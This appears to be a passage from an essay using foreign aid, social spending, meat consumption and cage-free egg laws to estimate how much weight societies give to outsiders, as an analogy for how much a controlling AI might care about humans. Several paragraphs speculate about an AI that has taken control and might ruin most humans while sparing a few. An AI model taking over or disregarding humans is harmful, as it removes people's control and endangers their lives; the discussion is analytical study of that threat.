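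Official development assistance, or aid, is money that governments give or lend on easy terms to poorer countries to help them develop. In the early 1960s, rich countries gave about 0.5 per cent of their combined national income. In 1970, the United Nations set a target of 0.7 per cent, which the donors as a group have never reached. Their share fell to about 0.33 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s and to about 0.22 per cent around 2000, then rose to 0.37 per cent in 2023.

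Since then it has dropped sharply. The share was 0.34 per cent in 2024 and 0.26 per cent in 2025, according to a press release from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026). For someone who earns $60,000, 0.26 per cent is $156 a year, while the UN target would come to $420. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 per cent. The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026, which would bring the share down to about 0.24 per cent if incomes grew by 2 per cent. The OECD changed how it counts loans in 2018, so older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable, but in 2025 the new method raised the total by only 1.6 per cent.

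In the budget model, an agent whose weights stay fixed never gives away a smaller share of her income as she gets richer. Incomes in rich countries have more than tripled since 1960, while the share of income these countries give to foreigners has roughly halved. So the weight they place on foreigners seems to have fallen, even though they give more money.

One reply is that many recipient countries have become richer too. South Korea received aid in the 1960s and now gives it. A donor whose concern hadn't changed would give less as fewer people needed her help. That might explain a slow decline over sixty years, but it can't explain a fall of nearly a quarter in a single year.

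Donors' incomes don't explain the recent changes either. In 2020, economic output fell by 4.1 per cent but aid rose by 4 per cent. In 2025, output grew by 1.7 per cent but aid fell sharply. Three quarters of that fall came from the United States, where a new government cut aid by 56.9 per cent. Americans' concern for foreigners probably didn't fall by more than half in the same year.

KFF, an American health-policy research group, has repeatedly found that Americans on average guess that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it takes about 1 per cent. Someone who believes aid takes a quarter of the budget and wants it cut to a tenth is unknowingly asking for a tenfold increase. So aid spending is better evidence of how much weight governments give to foreigners than of how much the public does.

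A government can accept a principle and then retreat from it when something else seems more urgent. Britain wrote the 0.7 per cent aid target into law in 2015, then cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut aid again, to 0.3 per cent by 2027, to pay for defence.

Donors spent about 13 per cent of the 2025 total, or $23 billion, on refugees inside their own countries. Donors and EU institutions together provided $44.9 billion to Ukraine and $29.2 billion to the whole of sub-Saharan Africa. Ukraine has fewer than 40 million people and sub-Saharan Africa more than 1.2 billion, so Ukrainians received over forty times as much per person. Even without the $20.4 billion that came through one large loan scheme, they received about 25 times as much. Ukrainians badly needed help, but European governments also had their own security to think about. Eurodad (2026),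 a network of campaign groups, complains that donors now use aid for strategic and commercial purposes. If so, even 0.26 per cent overstates the weight donors give to poor foreigners for their own sake.

### Social spending at home

Governments have spent far more on their own citizens than on foreign aid. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert traced countries' spending on tax-funded pensions, health care, unemployment pay, housing subsidies and relief for the poor. The typical country in his sample spent about 0.3 per cent of national output on these in 1880, less than 2 per cent in 1930, about 10 per cent in 1960 and about 20 per cent in 1980. OECD countries spent an average of about 21 per cent in 2024, some eighty times the share that donors gave in aid in 2025.

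Voters who cared only about themselves could have produced much of this, so it may not show that people give far more weight to their compatriots than they used to.

Suppose every worker earns 100 and has a 5 per cent chance of losing their job and living on 20. A tax of 4 per worker would pay for benefits that leave everyone with 96. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, every worker is better off with the tax, so a wholly selfish electorate would vote for it. Pensions and health care, which make up most social spending, partly work the same way, since nearly everyone expects to be old and may fall ill.

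Voting power can have a similar effect. Imagine five voters with incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £125,000. A 10 per cent tax, shared equally among them, gives each £5,000. The three poorest pay less than that, so they gain and can outvote the richest. If only the two richest can vote, the tax has no selfish supporters.

Lindert attributed much of the growth in social spending to the spread of the vote, ageing populations and rising incomes. He also described a "Robin Hood paradox", that governments have redistributed least from rich to poor when and where poverty and inequality were greatest. We would expect the opposite if concern for the poor were the main cause of redistribution, although very poor countries also have less to redistribute.

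He gave some credit to what he called social affinity: voters support benefits more readily when they can look at the recipients and think "that could be me". This is hard to classify, because a man who imagines himself unemployed may start to sympathise with unemployed people, or may just decide that he wants insurance.

English poor relief around 1800 should be a better test of concern, because its recipients could not vote. It cost about 2 per cent of national income, a great deal for the time. But the farmers who helped to run it needed labourers again at harvest, so they had a reason to support them through the winter. Support for adults disabled from birth is perhaps the clearest sign of concern in modern budgets, because healthy taxpayers know they will never be in that position, though they may worry that their children could be.

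Foreigners in distant countries can't vote in the donors' elections, and few taxpayers expect ever to change places with them, so aid doesn't insure taxpayers as domestic spending does. These two differences probably explain part of the gap between 21 per cent and 0.26 per cent, although people also feel closer to their compatriots. An AI that had taken control would not need humans' votes or fear becoming human, so aid is a better comparison for its case than domestic spending.

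### Concern for animals and the meat people eat

*Europe has spoken*, a campaign text from Ethical Marketing News, reports that 89 per cent of Europeans believe people should not farm animals in individual cages. The European Union and about a dozen American states have passed laws against the worst forms of confinement.

Over the same decades, people have eaten more meat. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's meat supply rose from about 23 kilograms per person in 1961 to well over 40 kilograms by 2022. The number of chickens killed each year rose from about 6.6 billion to about 75 billion over that period, or from about two per person to more than nine. The total for all land animals is now over 80 billion a year. Fish would add far more, but nobody counts most of them individually.

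The number of animals eaten has risen faster than the weight of meat because people have turned to chicken. It takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. Someone who switches from beef to chicken to protect her heart or the climate may cause many more animals to suffer without caring any less about them.

The increase in meat consumption also doesn't show that people in general care less about animals than they did in 1961. In China, the meat supply rose from about 4 kilograms per person to more than 60, mostly because people could afford more. A family that rarely ate pork because it was poor wasn't abstaining for the sake of pigs. Its concern for them may have stayed the same throughout, but been too weak to stop it from buying pork once it had the money.

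Countries that have been rich for decades are more informative, since most people there can already buy as much meat as they want. Germans ate about 60 kilograms each a year in the late 2010s and about 52 kilograms in 2023. That is a drop of about one-seventh, similar to the drop among the students who took the class on meat ethics. Some Germans probably gave animals more weight, but others were thinking of their health or the climate, and food prices rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Consumption rose slightly in 2024.

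### Proposition 12

In 2018 Californians voted on Proposition 12, which sets minimum space for breeding pigs, calves raised for veal and egg-laying hens. It also bans shops from selling pork, veal and eggs from farms that give the animals less space, including farms in other states. More than 7.5 million people, or 63 per cent of voters, supported it, according to *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* by Humane World for Animals, which campaigns for the law.

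Few of them had been buying food that met such standards. When Californians passed an earlier measure on hen cages in 2008, by almost the same margin, cage-free and organic eggs made up less than a tenth of American egg sales. In Massachusetts, 78 per cent of voters backed a similar law in 2016, when cage-free eggs were still a small part of the market. Agricultural economists call this the vote-buy gap.

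The gap is harder to interpret for pork. In 2021 the Dutch bank Rabobank estimated that less than 4 per cent of American sow housing met California's standard, so most shoppers could not have bought compliant pork even if they had wanted to.

The law made pork more expensive. Hawkins, Arita and Meyer, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated in 2024 that the cuts it covers cost about 20 per cent more in California after it took effect, and pork loin about 41 per cent more. Farmers may get only part of this increase. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, receives about 5 per cent more for hogs he sells in California, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). He is only one farmer, and his price is for the whole animal, while the law covers only some cuts.

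Pork producers fought the law up to the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2023, and then turned to Congress. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill by 224 votes to 200, mostly along party lines (Amundson and Block, 2026). The bill includes the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from enforcing such standards on livestock products from elsewhere. The National Pork Producers Council argues that separate state rules would leave farmers with a patchwork of regulations (Martin, 2026, *Proposition 12 Fight Puts U.S. Hog Production Rules Back in the Spotlight*).

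The Senate's agriculture committee approved its own version in September without the override. Its chairman, John Boozman, told an interviewer that he favours the measure but had found no Democrat who would support it (RFD-TV's *Boozman Explains Why Prop 12 Was Left Out*). At the end of November 2026, the full Senate had not voted on the bill. If the Senate passes it, the two chambers will have to agree on one text. Democrats take control of both in January 2027. Proposition 12 remains in force until Congress passes an override.

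### Why people vote for what they don't buy

A shopper pays only for the hens that lay her own eggs, but a voter can make millions of other people pay too. Suppose cage-free eggs cost the shopper an extra $10 a year and keep one hen out of a cage, and she thinks a year in a cage is as bad for the hen as losing $500 would be for herself. She will buy the eggs if she gives the hen a weight above 10 / 500, or 0.02, where her own weight is 1.

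Now suppose that a law would make ten million people buy such eggs. She still pays $10, but ten million hens benefit. If she ignores what the law costs everyone else, she will want it to pass as long as she gives each hen a weight above

10 / (500 × 10,000,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁹

The sugar duties could have won votes in the same way.

But the woman may care about her neighbours' money too, in which case she has to count what the law would take from them.

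| Weight she gives each neighbour's money | Weight on a hen needed to buy the eggs | Weight on a hen needed to support the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A voter who counts her neighbours' money as fully as her own has to care about hens as much to support the law as to buy the eggs. So a gap between votes and purchases may show that people care a little about hens and hardly at all about other people's grocery bills. But the gap may not reflect indifference to other people, since many of the neighbours may also want the law and be willing to pay for it.

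A single vote also almost never decides the result, so someone can express a kind opinion by voting yes with almost no effect on what she pays, even if higher prices would annoy her. If she acts on the same opinion in a shop, she is certain to pay the higher price.

Some of the gap has nothing to do with weight. The ballot asked people directly about cruelty, while a busy shopper may not think about hens at all. The 7.5 million people who voted yes were also fewer than one in five Californians, so most of the state's food is eaten by people who didn't vote yes. A breeding sow's piglets supply pork for dozens of people, so a shopper who switches spares only a small fraction of one sow's year of confinement, and may reasonably prefer a rule that covers everybody. Labels don't always help shoppers either. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* notes that labels in Europe generally cover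 eggs in their shells but not the eggs in pasta, mayonnaise or biscuits.

Purchases are still the better measure of weight, because the buyer gives something up. A woman who knows what cages are like, can easily find cage-free eggs and declines to pay $10 for them shows that her weight on the hen is below 0.02. If she votes for the law, we learn that it is above two billionths, or above some larger figure if she cares about her neighbours' money, which leaves a very wide range. Purchases can also overstate concern for hens, since people buy cage-free eggs because they think they taste better or are healthier.

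Californians have not repealed the law since prices rose, and the main effort to undo it has come from pork producers in other states. But this is weak evidence that voters accept the higher prices, because shoppers can no longer see the cheaper pork for comparison, and many probably don't know why a chop costs more than it used to. An opponent with money would have to organise a repeal vote before we could learn how much voters were willing to pay.

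### Cages in the European Union

European law has changed more slowly than European opinion. The EU has banned bare battery cages since 2012, but farmers may still use "enriched" cages, which have a nest, litter and perches. Each hen must have at least 750 square centimetres, of which about 600 are usable, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that 135.2 million hens, or 34.5 per cent of the flock, were in such cages in 2025. In 2021 the number was about 180 million.

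The End the Cage Age petition gathered 1,397,113 signatures, according to the European Commission's *End the Cage Age*. In 2021 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose by the end of 2023 a ban on cages for all the species in the petition. It missed that deadline and did not set another, so the organisers sued, and they won on 25 November 2026. According to the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), the Commission must give a new timeline as long as it still intends to act. The ruling does not require the EU to ban anything, and the Commission can appeal on points of law.

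The Commission had already said in July 2026 that it would propose new rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year, and for pigs by the middle of 2027. It has given no date for rabbits, ducks, geese or quail, according to tportal's *Povijesna presuda u EU-u*. The hen proposal is due on 9 December 2026. A leaked draft would give existing farms twelve years to convert, so if the law took effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the law first. Britain has proposed an earlier deadline of January 2032, but had not made a final decision by late November.

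The draft cites low costs. The Commission estimates that producing an egg would cost about 0.3 cents more, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks, and that shoppers would pay about 0.53 per cent more. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay roughly 60 cents. Excluding the cost of ending chick killing leaves 0.2 cents per egg, or about 53 cents a year for each hen, since a commercial hen lays about 266 eggs a year. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those already cage-free, the yearly cost is about €1.54 for each hen that leaves a cage.

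Producers expect to pay much more, at least €10 billion across the EU according to Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026). Even that is only about €22 for each of the EU's 450 million people, or less than €2 a year over the twelve years. Producers support the change in general but want a longer transition and more compensation. The slave owners of 1833 received both a transition and compensation.

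The delay also harms hens. If farms convert at a steady pace over twelve years, hens will together spend about another 800 million years in cages.

### More concern or lower costs

A shopper may start buying cage-free eggs because she cares more about hens, she has become richer, or the eggs have become cheaper. Suppose she would give up 0.1% of her income to keep hens out of cages, and the eggs cost an extra £30 a year.

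| | Income | Extra cost of the eggs | Most she would pay | Does she buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £20,000 | £30 | £20 | No |
| Her income doubles | £40,000 | £30 | £40 | Yes |
| The extra cost halves | £20,000 | £15 | £20 | Yes |
| Her concern doubles | £20,000 | £30 | £40 | Yes |

Sales figures look the same in the last three rows, but she gives hens more weight only in the last. To find a rise in weight, we would have to compare people at different times who had similar incomes and faced a similar extra cost.

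Half of the eggs that Spaniards eat now come from cage-free hens, according to Infobae. We can't say how much of that comes from greater concern for hens without knowing how the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs has changed, or how many supermarkets have stopped selling eggs from caged hens. The rise is encouraging for hens' welfare either way. But cheaper alternatives to caged eggs help hens only where somebody develops them, and that help may end if the price difference grows again.

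Aid does not have this difficulty, because higher incomes should have made giving easier and the share still fell. Helping people hasn't obviously become harder either, since donors can now pay for cheap vaccines and HIV drugs that didn't exist in 1960. If anything, a government whose concern hadn't changed would have had more reason to give.

### Small shares of large economies

Even 0.26 per cent of a very large income can do a great deal of good. In 2025, that share came to $174.3 billion in government aid. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that some of the best save a life for roughly $5,000. If governments could spend 1 per cent of their aid that well, they would save about 350,000 people a year. An AI that devoted 0.26 per cent of the Sun's output to humans would give them nearly six million times the sunlight that Earth catches.

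Christiano thought that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness, which seems too cautious given these figures. Aid alone is 2,600 times that share of the donors' income, though a good part of it may serve the donors' own interests.

Farmed animals don't benefit in the same way, because people also pay for what harms them. Groups that campaign for farmed animals spend a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide, which is a few millionths of the world's output of over $100 trillion. By Christiano's standard that is real kindness, and it may have freed many millions of hens from cages. But people spend more than a trillion dollars a year on meat, thousands of times as much. Most people who eat meat have nothing against animals. They want cheap food, and farmers can provide it by confining the animals closely.

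Rich countries can leave most poor foreigners alone, in which case even a little aid may make those people better off. Rich countries do harm some of them, by putting tariffs on poor farmers' crops and emitting much of the carbon that warms their fields, but most people in rich countries don't depend on foreigners' suffering for their food. A caged hen is harmed by the same society that cares slightly about her, and a donation elsewhere doesn't offset that harm for her.

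If an AI cared slightly about humans and its projects hardly affected them, a small gift of energy might be enough for them to live well. If it had a use for their bodies, labour or the surface of their planet, it might set aside a thousandth of its resources for a few fortunate humans and still ruin the rest. We could not tell which of these had happened from the share it spent on kindness.

The hens are a discouraging example because sparing them seems to cost so little. If the Commission's estimate is right, Europeans could end the use of cages for well under a euro per person per year, and most of them say they want to. Part of the explanation is that a society is not a single agent. Producers who will lose money, officials who miss deadlines and governments with other priorities can all delay or block what the public wants. A single AI might act on equally slight concern without these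 obstacles, but shoppers don't face them either, and in 2008 most American shoppers still bought the cheaper eggs.
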